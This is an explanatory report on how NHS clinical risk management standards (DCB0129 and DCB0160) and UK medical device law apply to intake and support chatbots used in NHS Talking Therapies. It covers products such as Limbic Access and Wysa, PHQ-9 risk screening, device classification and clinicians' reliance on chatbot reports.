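# Clinical safety governance for chatbots deployed in NHS services

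## NHS chatbots and the two sets of safety rules that cover them

Clinical safety governance means identifying how health software could harm patients, reducing the chance that it does, and recording who accepted the remaining risk. In England it now covers chatbots, which NHS services use to take referrals, ask screening questions and support patients between appointments. They are used especially in NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression, the national programme of psychological treatment for adults. Both the NHS standards on clinical risk management and medical device law apply to these chatbots. The two sets of rules overlap, but complying with one does not satisfy the other.

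### From self-referral to assessment

NHS Talking Therapies started in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), a name that older documents still use. Its services treat depression and anxiety disorders, including panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. A single clinician treats each patient, without a wider team, which limits whom the services can help. Under NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last updated in March 2024, suicidal thoughts do not automatically exclude anyone, since they are often part of anxiety and depression, but a person with clear plans or a current intent to act on them needs a more specialist service. Intake staff must therefore expect many patients to mention suicidal thoughts, and must quickly identify those who need a more specialist service.

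NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) counts 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026. In the same year, 1.17 million referrals "accessed" a service (which means at least one session that included some treatment), and 674,683 finished a course of treatment. The three figures do not follow one group of people, so subtracting one from another does not give a drop-out rate.

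GPs, hospitals and community organisations refer patients, and patients can also refer themselves. NHS England encourages self-referral, partly because people who refer themselves better reflect the ethnic make-up of the local population and are more likely to have conditions that services tend to miss, such as social anxiety disorder.

A self-referral begins when the patient contacts the service by phone, online form or chatbot. Vita Health Group, which provides these services, lets patients choose between a "digital referral assistant" and the telephone. The service then checks the patient's age and where their GP is located, and looks for signs of risk. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, reports in its *Committee discussion* that an administrator checks eligibility in some services and a clinician in others,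 and that this check may wait until the first appointment. If anything in the referral raises a concern about risk, a healthcare professional contacts the patient to make sure they are safe, learn more and direct them to the right service.

Patients who raise no such concern wait for an assessment. Every patient should have one with a trained clinician, who identifies the main problem, decides whether the service suits it, discusses risk and agrees a safety plan with the patient for use in a crisis.

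Much of the danger arises during that wait. A health minister, Zubir Ahmed, told Parliament in March 2026 that the average time from referral to first appointment was 21.5 days in 2024/25, and that 118,988 referrals were still waiting for a first appointment at the end of 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026) reproduces the answer). The programme meets its own target, which is for 75% of patients who finish treatment to have started within six weeks. NHS England's *Waiting Times* (2026) gives a figure of 85.2% for June 2026. But meeting that target does little to help a patient who has typed something alarming into a chatbot at midnight if nobody has noticed and the next planned conversation with a clinician is, on average, three weeks away.

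### The questionnaires: PHQ-9 and GAD-7

Two short questionnaires come up throughout this subject. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) measures depression. It has nine questions on how often a problem has bothered the patient over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. The Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) measures anxiety with seven questions scored the same way, for a total of 0 to 21. Talking Therapies services count a patient as a clinical case if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7.

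The ninth PHQ-9 question matters most for safety. It covers both thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of self-harm, so a patient who answers "nearly every day" scores 3 whether they have a passive wish not to wake up or a plan to harm themselves that night. The total score can also hide the answer to this question. A patient who scores 3 on the ninth item and 1 on six others has a total of 9, which is below the threshold for depression, while a patient who reports no such thoughts but scores 3 on every other item has a total of 24. Software that acts on the total alone will therefore badly misjudge some patients' risk.

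The answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question is a limited guide to risk. NHS England calls standardised risk questions "very poor predictors of risk when used in isolation". It notes that, among people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, four in five were rated "low risk" at their most recent contact. It advises clinicians to take a worrying answer seriously, never to treat a reassuring one as proof of safety, and to replace low, medium and high risk categories with safety planning for everyone. When patients fill in questionnaires remotely before an appointment, the service also needs a system for spotting and acting on risk in the answers, even if the patient then misses the appointment. A chatbot that collects the PHQ-9 at referral creates the same need, but a clinician may not yet have met the patient.

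### What the intake chatbots collect and pass on

The NHS calls these products "digital front doors". NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) recommended two of them for use in Talking Therapies for three years, provided they have the necessary approvals and their makers collect better evidence during that time. The approvals include approval under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS checklist for digital products.

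Limbic Access, from the British company Limbic, is a web chatbot that takes the patient through a referral as a conversation. It gathers contact details, demographics, eligibility information and symptoms, and administers the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how far a problem interferes with daily life. Talking Therapies services use six questionnaires for particular anxiety disorders. To choose further questions, Limbic Access uses the patient's scores and stated goal for therapy to estimate which questionnaire is most appropriate, according to NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026). Staff receive a report with a summary of the patient's concerns, risk levels, clinical notes, questionnaire results and "diagnosis predictions".

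Two items in that report are hard to reconcile with national policy. The report contains risk levels, although clinicians are not supposed to sort patients by level of risk. Limbic Access can also suggest a "problem descriptor", the diagnostic label that steers treatment, before the full assessment by a clinician at which the manual says it should be chosen. NICE left that function out of its evaluation for this reason. Neither feature is necessarily unsafe, but the safety of both depends on how much weight a busy clinician gives to a risk level or descriptor already in the report.

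Wysa Digital Referral Assistant does a similar job in a different order. It starts with demographic questions and immediately directs people elsewhere if their age or GP's location makes them ineligible. If the referral goes ahead, it administers the same three questionnaires and offers mindfulness exercises along the way. It flags some patients for a healthcare professional to review, using criteria that vary by service. The service receives a summary report, and the referral data go straight into its patient record system. Because the eligibility questions come first, someone the chatbot turns away may leave before reaching the ninth PHQ-9 question.

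In July 2025 NICE said that about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access and that Wysa's product was live in "several". Limbic has since raised its own figure, saying it "has served" 45% of services and assessed over 500,000 patients. That could include services that have stopped using the product, so 45% is better read as an upper figure for current use. Either way, the NHS is past piloting these chatbots and now uses them routinely. Prices are modest. Limbic charges £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, depending on volume. Wysa charges £1.39 to £3.90, plus £10,180 to set up each service in the first year.

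NICE's committee concluded that the products were "low risk to use with further evidence generation" because patients can still refer themselves in other ways, users report high satisfaction, the companies say their products do not automatically exclude anyone, and the chatbot informs a clinician's judgement without replacing it. These reasons are fair for a tool that gathers information, but they are much less relevant to the risk that a disclosure goes unread. A disclosure is anything a patient tells the chatbot that indicates a risk of harm to themselves or others. The committee noted a lack of evidence on what happens to people who cannot get into the service or are referred elsewhere. Its other evidence was thin, with ten sources for Limbic Access, many of them from the company or from authors with ties to it, and only the company's own responses to NICE for Wysa. Clinical and patient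 experts also worried that the software might select what it shows to clinicians in ways that lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Patients use other chatbots later in their care. Limbic's *Terms of Use* distinguish Limbic Access from Limbic Care, a mobile app for patients. The company's entry in a supplier directory, GovNet's *Limbic*, describes Limbic Care as a generative AI companion that offers therapeutic content before and between sessions. Patients use such a product for weeks and can make a disclosure at any point. The government also plans more digital intake. In February 2026 Ahmed confirmed that it would create a digital front door for mental health care in the NHS App, in an answer that also appears in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026).

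### Two regimes side by side

Two clinical risk management standards cover NHS chatbots. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which is responsible for the chatbot's design, and DCB0160 applies to the deploying organisation, the NHS trust or other provider that offers the chatbot to its patients. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, to lead the work. According to NHS England's guidance for GP practices, the manufacturer assesses the product's risks and gives its findings to the deploying organisation, which then considers how it will configure and use the product locally and what could go wrong there.

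Each assessment produces a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The log lists each hazard, or potential source of harm to a patient, with its causes, controls and risk score. The report argues from this evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

By contrast, the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover any product, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), counts triage, screening and flagging among the tasks that can give mental health software a medical purpose. The manufacturer must work out whether its product qualifies as a medical device. Products that qualify fall into risk classes. Wysa's assistant is in Class I, the lowest, and Limbic Access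 is in Class IIa, the next one up.

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 | Medical device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | The manufacturer | The deploying organisation | The manufacturer, with an outside body for Class IIa and above |
| To what | Health software as designed and built, whether or not it is a device | The same software as one organisation sets it up and uses it | Products with a medical purpose, including software |
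| Where | England | England | Great Britain; Northern Ireland follows EU rules |
| Main output | Hazard log and clinical safety case report for the product | Hazard log and clinical safety case report for the local use | UKCA or CE mark and registration with the MHRA |

The AI and Digital Regulations Service, an advice site that several national regulators run together, says that a manufacturer with a certified device must also comply with DCB0129, even though device makers already manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971. ISO 14971 covers risks to patients, users and the environment, while DCB0129 covers only clinical risk to patients in NHS use and also requires a clinical safety officer.

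The case for DCB0160 is even stronger, because a product's certificate cannot cover the service around it. Two trusts that buy Wysa's assistant may choose different criteria for flagging a patient, and only one may have a clinician reading flags on Saturdays, yet the chatbot carries the same mark in both. Companies are responsible for only half of the digital clinical safety assurance process, and the trust is responsible for the other half, although one clinical expert said during NICE's evaluation that managing clinical risk through that process was the companies' responsibility.

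Five national bodies have a part in all this:

- NHS England publishes the two standards and sets national policy for Talking Therapies.
- The MHRA regulates medical devices across the UK and collects reports of safety problems through its Yellow Card scheme.
- NICE evaluates treatments and technologies and recommends whether the NHS should use them.
- The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects providers of health and adult social care in England.
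- NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against NHS organisations in England.

### The standards since 2009

The NHS adopted the two standards in 2009, when its main concern was large hospital and GP record systems. NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* gives their original names as DSCN 14/2009 and DSCN 18/2009. Adoption was slow. Safehand (2016), a clinical safety consultancy, recalled that the first version overwhelmed people with a clinical background and that applying it took an experienced safety engineer. After a consultation, the agency then in charge of NHS computing rewrote both standards, which became ISB 0129 and ISB 0160. NHS England's *DCB0129* (2018) dates the release of the revised manufacturer's standard to February 2013. The current prefix, DCB, comes from the Data Coordination Board, which later took over approving NHS information standards.

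The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave NHS clinical safety standards a basis in law. It requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them, although many NHS web pages call them "mandatory". The last full update, in 2018, extended the standards to medical device functions that form part of a health IT system, but not to software built into a physical device. Since then, both the standards and medical device regulations have applied to any chatbot that counts as a medical device.

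Those 2018 texts are still the current versions, and services must apply them to any chatbot they launch, although they predate generative AI products such as Limbic Care. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says AI brings risks that the standards "do not adequately address". In 11 focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025, manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers named AI governance among the critical gaps and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. They also wanted to keep the standards and found no existing alternative. A public consultation followed, from 29 June to 11 September 2026 according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach to revising the standards.

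## Deciding whether an intake chatbot is a medical device, and of which class

Unlike the clinical risk management standards, medical device law applies to an intake chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a device. The manufacturer must first decide whether it does, and then which class it belongs to. The manufacturer certifies a Class I device itself and registers it with the MHRA, but an outside body must assess a Class IIa device. A mistake in either decision can lead to patients using a chatbot that has not had an assessment the law requires.

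The MHRA's guidance on digital mental health technology (version 1.3, July 2026) sets a two-part test. Software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the data it receives, which the MHRA calls "sufficient functionality". Both parts depend on the intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer says the product is for. The manufacturer's statements count wherever they appear, including labels, instructions, technical documents, adverts and social media. The MHRA also suggests testing those statements against what typical users understand and how they use the product.

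### Does it have a medical purpose?

To have a medical purpose, software must both perform a clinical task and target a clinical condition or its symptoms. An app that tracks an athlete's mental performance does a clinical task (monitoring) but doesn't target a condition. An app that tracks anxiety levels over time does both, so it has a medical purpose. Software that only books appointments or requests prescriptions does administrative work and has no medical purpose.

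A manufacturer might try to avoid the second condition by describing its chatbot as a well-being product for people whose symptoms are too mild to diagnose. The MHRA gives three signs that such a product is in fact for people with clinical symptoms:

- its labels, instructions or marketing point that way;
- it includes a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, and people can carry on using it whatever they score;
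- an NHS service uses or recommends it.

The last of these makes sense because NHS services exist to treat people who are ill. Many people who open a Talking Therapies chatbot will have a diagnosable anxiety disorder or depression, however the chatbot is labelled. An intake chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 to everyone will usually show two of the three signs from launch.

A chatbot that only books appointments for an NHS service has no medical purpose. Its use in the NHS shows whom it is for, but not that it performs a clinical task. It gains a medical purpose once it scores a questionnaire, screens for risk or ranks referrals by urgency.

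Clinicians can also change a product's regulatory status without the manufacturer doing anything. In one of the MHRA's examples, a company's website describes a well-being app, but GPs and their colleagues regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The company must then either treat the app as a medical device or make sure clinicians stop recommending it.

### Does it do enough with the data?

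To judge functionality, the MHRA divides a product into functions, such as signing in or filling out a questionnaire, and each function into computational tasks.

| Task | What the software does | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stores information without changing it | Low |
| B | Passes information on without changing or prioritising it | Low |
| C | Shows fixed content that the user picks, like a chapter in a digital book | Low |
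| D | Applies a calculation or algorithm that the user can easily verify | Low |
| E | Produces an interactive or personalised output | High |
| F | Applies a calculation or algorithm that the user cannot easily verify | High |
| G | Processes information using AI | High |

A function that performs only tasks A to D has low functionality and falls outside device law, even if its purpose is medical. A single task from E to G gives it high functionality, and with a medical purpose that is likely to make it a medical device. (Several worked examples in the guidance carry the wrong letters. One labels AI processing as C, for instance, so it is safer to go by the descriptions.)

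Manufacturers will most want to claim Task D, but it is the hardest to prove. They must tell users what the tool is for, what its limits are, how it works, how it was developed and validated, and where to find out more, and they must present the result so that users can check it. They also need user studies showing that a typical user reliably notices a wrong score without even a calculator. A PHQ-9 on a fixed form can pass, because the patient can see the nine answers, the points for each and the total. A graph of PHQ-9 scores over time can pass too. But if the software uses means and standard deviations to flag unusually high scores in red, the MHRA does not accept that users can easily verify the result. Task D comes from British guidance, so a manufacturer seeking the EU's CE mark cannot use it.

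### Four designs

The guidance works through 29 functions. Four of them are close to what an intake service might buy or build.

| Design | What the software does | Human checking | Tasks | Functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sign-in form | Stores the user's name, email address and date of birth | None in the example | A | Low |
| Generative sign-in chatbot | Asks for name, date of birth and symptoms, and writes its own replies | None in the example | A, G | High |
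| Messages to an e-coach | Stores each message and passes it on unsorted | The coach reads and answers every message within 24 hours | A, B | Low |
| E-coach with risk assessment | Passes on the user's answers, rates their risk and lists the high-risk users | The coach does not check all the ratings | A, B, F | High |

If an NHS service uses all four for patients with anxiety or depression, the generative chatbot and the risk assessment are likely to be medical devices, but the form and the simple messaging service are not.

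The generative chatbot has high functionality because an AI model interprets what the person types and composes a reply, which in the MHRA's example is meant to make signing in feel welcoming and compassionate. This applies even if the manufacturer doesn't claim that the chatbot assesses anyone. The chatbot also asks about symptoms and the form does not, but a fixed form that only stored a description of symptoms would still be performing task A. By the same reasoning, a PHQ-9 that is outside device law on a fixed form would probably come within it if a generative model asked the questions in conversation.

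For the two e-coach designs, the answer depends on how much a person checks. The MHRA treats the risk algorithm as hard to verify because the coach has too many users to check every result. Suppose a coach has 30 users and reads all their answers beside the algorithm's ratings. The coach will see when a rating is wrong, and the manufacturer could at least try to argue that the algorithm belongs under task D. With 300 users, the coach reads only the answers on the high-risk list, and nobody notices when the algorithm wrongly rates someone as low risk. The software is the same in both cases, so the manufacturer's legal argument depends on staffing, which the deploying organisation controls and can change at any time.

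If people check every message, the messaging service falls outside device law, but it is not necessarily safer. A coach who answers everything within 24 hours may not read a message sent at midnight until late the next day, whereas an algorithm could flag it within seconds. A service that drops the algorithm to avoid device regulation loses that speed, and its DCB0160 assessment must address the delay.

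Most intake products combine several functions. The MHRA lets manufacturers treat each function that qualifies as a medical device as a separate device, or treat the whole product as one device. Either way, the manufacturer needs evidence that the combination is safe. A trust that sees a UKCA or CE mark on a chatbot should therefore ask which parts of the product the mark covers.

### Class I or Class IIa

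Great Britain still classifies devices under rules from a 1993 EU directive, whose drafters had largely physical equipment in mind. The rules count software as an "active" device, along with powered equipment. Rule 9 places active devices that treat patients by giving energy to the body or exchanging energy with it in Class IIa or higher. Rule 10 places active devices for diagnosis in Class IIa if they meet one of several criteria, such as that they "allow direct diagnosis". Rule 12 puts all other active devices in Class I.

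A chatbot delivers no energy, so it belongs in Class I unless rule 10 applies. Hardian Health's *Regulation of Digital Mental Health Technologies* likewise puts many such products in Class I in the UK unless they allow direct diagnosis. An intake chatbot's class therefore depends almost entirely on what "direct diagnosis" means.

According to the MHRA, a device allows direct diagnosis if any one of these is true:

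- it provides the diagnosis by itself;
- it provides "decisive information" for making a diagnosis;
- someone claims that it can perform a clinician's diagnostic tasks or support a clinician in performing them.

If the output goes to a member of the public, an indicative diagnosis may be enough.

Whether a tool's output counts as decisive information depends on how staff use it. Even if a tool reports only that a patient probably has social anxiety disorder and leaves the diagnosis to a clinician, the MHRA may treat that output as decisive, and the tool as Class IIa, if staff rely on it to decide what happens to the patient. The same applies to the probability of symptoms that are "highly correlated" with mental health conditions.

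The MHRA's guidance illustrates Class IIa with Example 14, a tool that collects information from patients, summarises it with AI or other complex algorithms and reports how likely various conditions are. Clinicians rely on the report to make indicative diagnoses, triage patients and choose treatment pathways. They spend less time with each patient during assessment, and the evidence shows that their assessments are more accurate, so fewer patients have to change treatment later.

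Manufacturers want to show NHS buyers results like the shorter assessments and fewer changes of treatment in Example 14, but these are also signs that clinicians rely on the tool's output. A company that advertises them will find it harder to argue that its tool only supplies background information.

Before putting the product on the market, a manufacturer that still believes its tool belongs in Class I must obtain evidence that clinicians do not treat the output as decisive. It must then keep monitoring how they use it. The MHRA suggests building some of this into the product. The software could require clinicians to record what other information they used, and could mark the cases where that information led them to go against the tool.

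A high acceptance rate in such records is ambiguous. If clinicians accept the tool's suggestion in 95 of 100 assessments, the tool may be usually right and the clinicians careful, or the clinicians may have stopped checking. The cases in which the suggestion was wrong are more informative. If clinicians corrected nearly all of them, they were using other information, but if they corrected hardly any, the output had become decisive, regardless of the instructions for use.

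### Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant

Limbic Access is in Class IIa and Wysa's assistant is in Class I, although they do much the same job. The clearest difference is that Limbic Access predicts diagnoses. Limbic's Carrington (2023), in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, announced the Class IIa certification and said that the product could classify the eight common disorders that Talking Therapies services treat, and that it supports therapists and augments their assessments. Both statements fit the MHRA's definition of direct diagnosis. He also claimed 45% fewer changes in treatment and 23.5% shorter assessments, which closely match Example 14. NICE's evaluation describes Wysa's assistant as gathering information, scoring questionnaires and flagging patients for review. Under rule 10, this difference in function could explain the difference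 in class, though it does not show what either company's own reasons were.

The rules apply less clearly to risk flags. Rule 10 is about diagnosis, and being at risk of suicide is not a diagnosis. But suicidal thoughts are a symptom closely associated with depression, and the MHRA's wording on correlated symptoms could cover a flag if staff relied on it alone to decide whom to call. A manufacturer of a Class I product that flags risk would be wise to collect evidence on how services use its flags as well as its summaries. A product's class currently depends more on whether it names a condition than on how much harm a missed disclosure could cause.

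An outside body must assess a Class IIa device before launch, either an approved body for the UKCA mark or a notified body for the CE mark. SGS, a testing and certification company, assessed Limbic Access and reviewed clinical evidence from more than 60,000 referrals, according to Carrington. A Class I manufacturer must also comply with device law, but no outside body reviews its evidence before launch.

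Even so, a trust should note that the results Carrington lists cover changes of treatment, assessment time, drop-out and waiting times, but not the number of disclosures the chatbot missed. He also puts the product's accuracy in classifying disorders at 93% without defining accuracy. If each patient has exactly one of eight disorders and the tool gives a yes or no for each, a tool that always answered "no" would be right seven times out of eight, or 87.5% of the time. The 93% figure is far more impressive if it means that the tool picked the correct disorder for 93 patients in 100. A trust can ask the manufacturer which definition it used.

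A Class I registration is not a sign of quality either. At an MHRA workshop in February 2026, participants worried that companies were presenting self-certification as a mark of quality for commercial gain. They wanted the MHRA to explain publicly that a device's class reflects the level of oversight and does not guarantee safety.

### How far clinicians rely on the report

NICE called both products low risk partly because a clinician still makes the assessment, whereas the MHRA is more concerned with how far the clinician relies on the output. NICE's judgement also did not cover Limbic's problem descriptors, the function most like a diagnosis. That judgement holds only if clinicians reach their own view, and NICE's committee lacked good evidence that they do.

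NICE says it remains unclear how these products affect clinical decisions. Its experts asked for studies comparing patients who came through a chatbot with those who came by other routes. They also suggested checking the problem descriptors that clinicians choose against a "gold standard" assessment. Without such studies, nobody can say how often a report changes a clinician's mind, or whether the change is for the better.

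The expected benefits also suggest that clinicians will rely on the report. The experts told NICE that better information before the appointment could lead to more accurate diagnoses and better choices of treatment, which can happen only if the report influences clinicians. If a misleading report influences them just as much, having a clinician involved offers less protection than NICE assumes.

Time is another point of difference. Limbic Access reportedly saves 12.7 minutes per assessment, according to a peer-reviewed study, and Wysa reports that its product saves 16 to 21 minutes. The experts said services would use that time for better conversations rather than shorten appointments, whereas staff in the MHRA's Example 14 spend less time with patients. But a service under pressure from waiting lists could easily start shortening appointments, and a clinician with less time to question the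 patient has to rely more on the report.

A deploying organisation can find out which situation it is in by comparing the chatbot's reports with clinicians' final assessments, looking for cases in which the clinician disagreed, and checking whether appointments have become shorter since the launch. The results would help the manufacturer defend its classification and show the trust how much protection its clinicians provide.

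### When a chatbot does more than its maker intended

The test starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. This works well for a form or questionnaire, which can do only what its designers built it to do, but less well for a large language model, the kind of AI behind most current chatbots, because the model can answer questions its manufacturer never planned for.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published in June 2026, starts from the point that a manufacturer's intentions do not always determine what a language model produces, especially without technical limits on its answers. The report records a February workshop of companies, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives, held as part of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing how device rules apply to AI products. It gives participants' views and is not MHRA policy.

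An intake chatbot can gain a diagnostic function without anyone at the manufacturer deciding to add one. Suppose the manufacturer states that the chatbot only gathers information, and a patient describes nightmares and panic after a car crash and asks, "Do I have PTSD?" A reply that the symptoms are consistent with PTSD gives a member of the public an indicative diagnosis, which may count as direct diagnosis under the MHRA's guidance.

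The workshop's participants thought that "You have this disease" probably suggested a medical device, but they did not think that "You may have this disease" did. Manufacturers should be cautious about relying on this distinction, because the existing guidance on indicative diagnoses for lay users is stricter. There is better support for the participants' view that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is not enough, and that what the product actually does should determine whether it is a medical device.

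They wanted manufacturers to build limits into the software. A chatbot could answer only within a defined set of uses, refuse to give diagnoses, and direct people to professional help when they type something that suggests high risk. However, people who find a regulated chatbot too restrictive may turn to a general-purpose one that will answer anything. This is less likely with an intake chatbot than with a health coach, because a person who wants NHS treatment has a reason to finish the referral.

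Patients are also unlikely to notice when a chatbot goes beyond its purpose, since few of them know what that purpose is. The participants saw clinicians and the health service as the "smoke detectors". In Talking Therapies, staff therefore need to know what the chatbot should not do, and need somewhere to report it when a patient says the chatbot told them what was wrong.

One of the two products the workshop discussed was TORTUS, an AI scribe that turns recordings of consultations into clinical notes. Its manufacturer has declared it Class I. Participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians learn that the notes are accurate and stop checking them, so the check that was supposed to make the product safe gradually disappears. The same could happen with intake reports. Evidence from the first month of use, when staff are still wary, may therefore not support a Class I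 claim a year later.

The MHRA issued separate guidance on scribes in July 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the MHRA's position that products are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The Royal College of Physicians objected that regulators might treat similar tools differently because of how companies market them rather than how they work in practice. Intake chatbots also write summaries for clinicians, but their manufacturers cannot assume that the same exemption applies, because an intake chatbot conducts the conversation itself, usually with no clinician present, while a scribe records a clinician's conversation.

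### The EU's stricter rule and Britain's 2026 draft

The EU regulation that replaced the 1993 directive has a rule for software, Rule 11. It puts software in Class IIa if the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The MHRA expects almost all mental health software that counts as a device to be at least Class IIa under Rule 11. The regulation applies in Northern Ireland, and many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so a company that sells an app through them has to meet both the EU's rules and Great Britain's. A web chatbot that serves only English trusts doesn't have to meet the EU's rules.

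The UK government is also replacing the old rules. On 8 May, the MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations for comment. According to *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (Abreo, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the draft relies heavily on EU law but has no equivalent of rule 11. The draft seems to deal with software under the general rules for active devices.

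Critics attacked the draft within days. HSJ's *Revealed*, a report in a trade journal for health service managers, quoted sector experts who called the proposals "a disgrace" and said they risked creating the developed world's lowest barrier to entry for high-risk AI devices. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises the critics' argument that software that diagnoses a condition could face more scrutiny than software that treats it. On this argument, a company could certify its own chatbot for treating severe mental illness, in the same class as a walking stick. ORCHA, which sells assessments of health technology, identifies two of the critics as Hugh Harvey of Hardian Health and Ana Burman of Flok Health.

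The criticism is right about the classes, but the gap already exists. Under the present rules, a therapy chatbot that delivers no energy and makes no diagnosis falls into Class I through rule 12. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the draft as leaving the provisions on software unchanged and, if so, the gap would remain. It matters less for an intake chatbot, which hands the patient over to a clinician, than for a companion app that talks to patients for weeks between appointments.

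In its July guidance, published after the criticism, the MHRA describes the legal text on classifying software under the new framework as "still being developed". DAC Beachcroft presumed that the regulator was waiting for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the government had set up to advise on a future framework.

The commission reported in September 2026 and agreed with much of the critics' case. According to HTN, it found that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, which limits understanding of their risks and benefits. It said that some may need oversight beyond self-registration before deployment, and called for a classification system that accounts for clinical risk. In October the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Accepting them does not change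 the law, however, and the draft that critics objected to was already well advanced. Hogan Lovells expected the draft to be adopted in late 2026 (*UK medical devices reform*).

The draft, as Abreo describes it, would ban claims that could mislead people about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance, including claims that promote uses its assessment did not cover. The MHRA could require a company to change or withdraw such claims. The ban would help buyers regardless of any changes to device classes, because a manufacturer could no longer register a chatbot as a simple information-gatherer and advertise it to trusts as a diagnostic aid.

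Until the classification rules change, a company can certify its own therapy chatbot and offer it to the NHS. Staff at a trust considering buying it may then be the first people outside the company to examine its safety evidence.

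## What the manufacturer and the NHS service must each do before launch

The manufacturer produces most of a chatbot's safety evidence under DCB0129, and trust staff examine the evidence under DCB0160. The two standards set out nearly the same steps, but the manufacturer has to follow them without knowing who will read the chatbot's flags at the services that buy it.

| Step | Manufacturer, under DCB0129 | Deploying organisation, under DCB0160 |
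|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Covers design, testing and later versions | Covers set-up, launch, daily use and eventual removal |
| Clinical safety officer | Leads the safety work on the product | Leads the safety work on the local use |
| Hazard identification | Looks for ways the software could fail or mislead | Looks for ways the software, staff and local systems could fail together |
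| Risk evaluation and control | Can change the software | Can change settings, staffing, training and procedures |
| Clinical safety case report | Argues that the product is safe for its intended purpose | Argues that this service can use it safely |
| Approval | Top management authorises the release | An executive authorises the deployment |
| Release | Hands over the product, the report and a list of controls the service must run | Opens the chatbot to patients once those controls work |

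### Which chatbots the standards cover

NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* limits both standards to products that influence the direct care of patients in real time or close to it. They apply to an intake chatbot, because staff use its report to decide whom to call and how soon, but not to a tool that only produces statistics about a population.

According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the standards do not apply to standalone medical device software that is not part of a health IT system, even if the NHS uses it. A manufacturer might claim this exemption for a chatbot that emails its reports to the service and connects to nothing else. The claim would be much weaker for Wysa's assistant, which writes referral data straight into the patient record system. In either case, a trust can make compliance a condition of purchase and assess its own use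 of the product. It would be wise to do both, because an unread disclosure is equally dangerous whether it arrives by email or in the patient record.

### The risk management plan

Each organisation begins with a plan that sets out what safety work it will do, when, and who will do it. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) outlines such a plan for an NHS organisation. The plan describes the system and its clinical setting, and assigns safety activities to each phase of the system's life. It names the people responsible for each activity, any specialists or testers they need, and the people who can approve documents. It sets the criteria for estimating risks and deciding which are acceptable, and lists the events that will trigger a review.

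It helps to set the launch criteria before the work starts, because a team that has spent six months preparing a launch will be tempted to find the remaining risks acceptable. That is harder if the team has already written down, for example, that the service will not launch while a disclosure could wait more than one working day for a clinician.

Planning should match the system's size and what it does for patients. An appointment reminder needs a short plan, while a chatbot that asks people about suicidal thoughts at any hour needs a longer one, reviewed when the manufacturer changes the software or the service opens it to a new group of patients.

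### The clinical safety officer

The clinical safety officer must approve the plan before anyone uses it, so the appointment has to come early. The officer must be senior, trained and currently registered with a professional body such as the General Medical Council or the Nursing and Midwifery Council, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* In its 2026 consultation, NHS England describes this rule more broadly, as covering any registered health or care professional, including a social worker. It also asks whether experienced people without registration should be able to do the job.

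Registration gives the officer a professional duty that does not depend on the employer, but it does not show that the officer knows the clinical area. A hospital pharmacist could meet all three conditions without having assessed anyone for suicide risk. For an intake chatbot, the officer therefore needs help from someone who carries out Talking Therapies assessments, and the plan should name that person.

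The rules on training have become looser. The Birmingham policy requires a one-day workshop run by NHS Digital, the former national NHS technology agency. The old DTAC form also required the manufacturer's officer to take NHS Digital's training, but NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* explains that the new form does not. One day was little preparation for judging a language model, but the requirement gave buyers a common minimum. A trust now has to ask what training the manufacturer's officer has had and which products the officer has assessed before.

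#### What the officer signs, and what someone else decides

At Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust, the officer reviews and approves the plan, the hazard log and the clinical safety case report, and checks that the evidence on file is complete and supports the report. The officer then advises the executive lead whether the system is safe to deploy, and raises any unacceptable risk.

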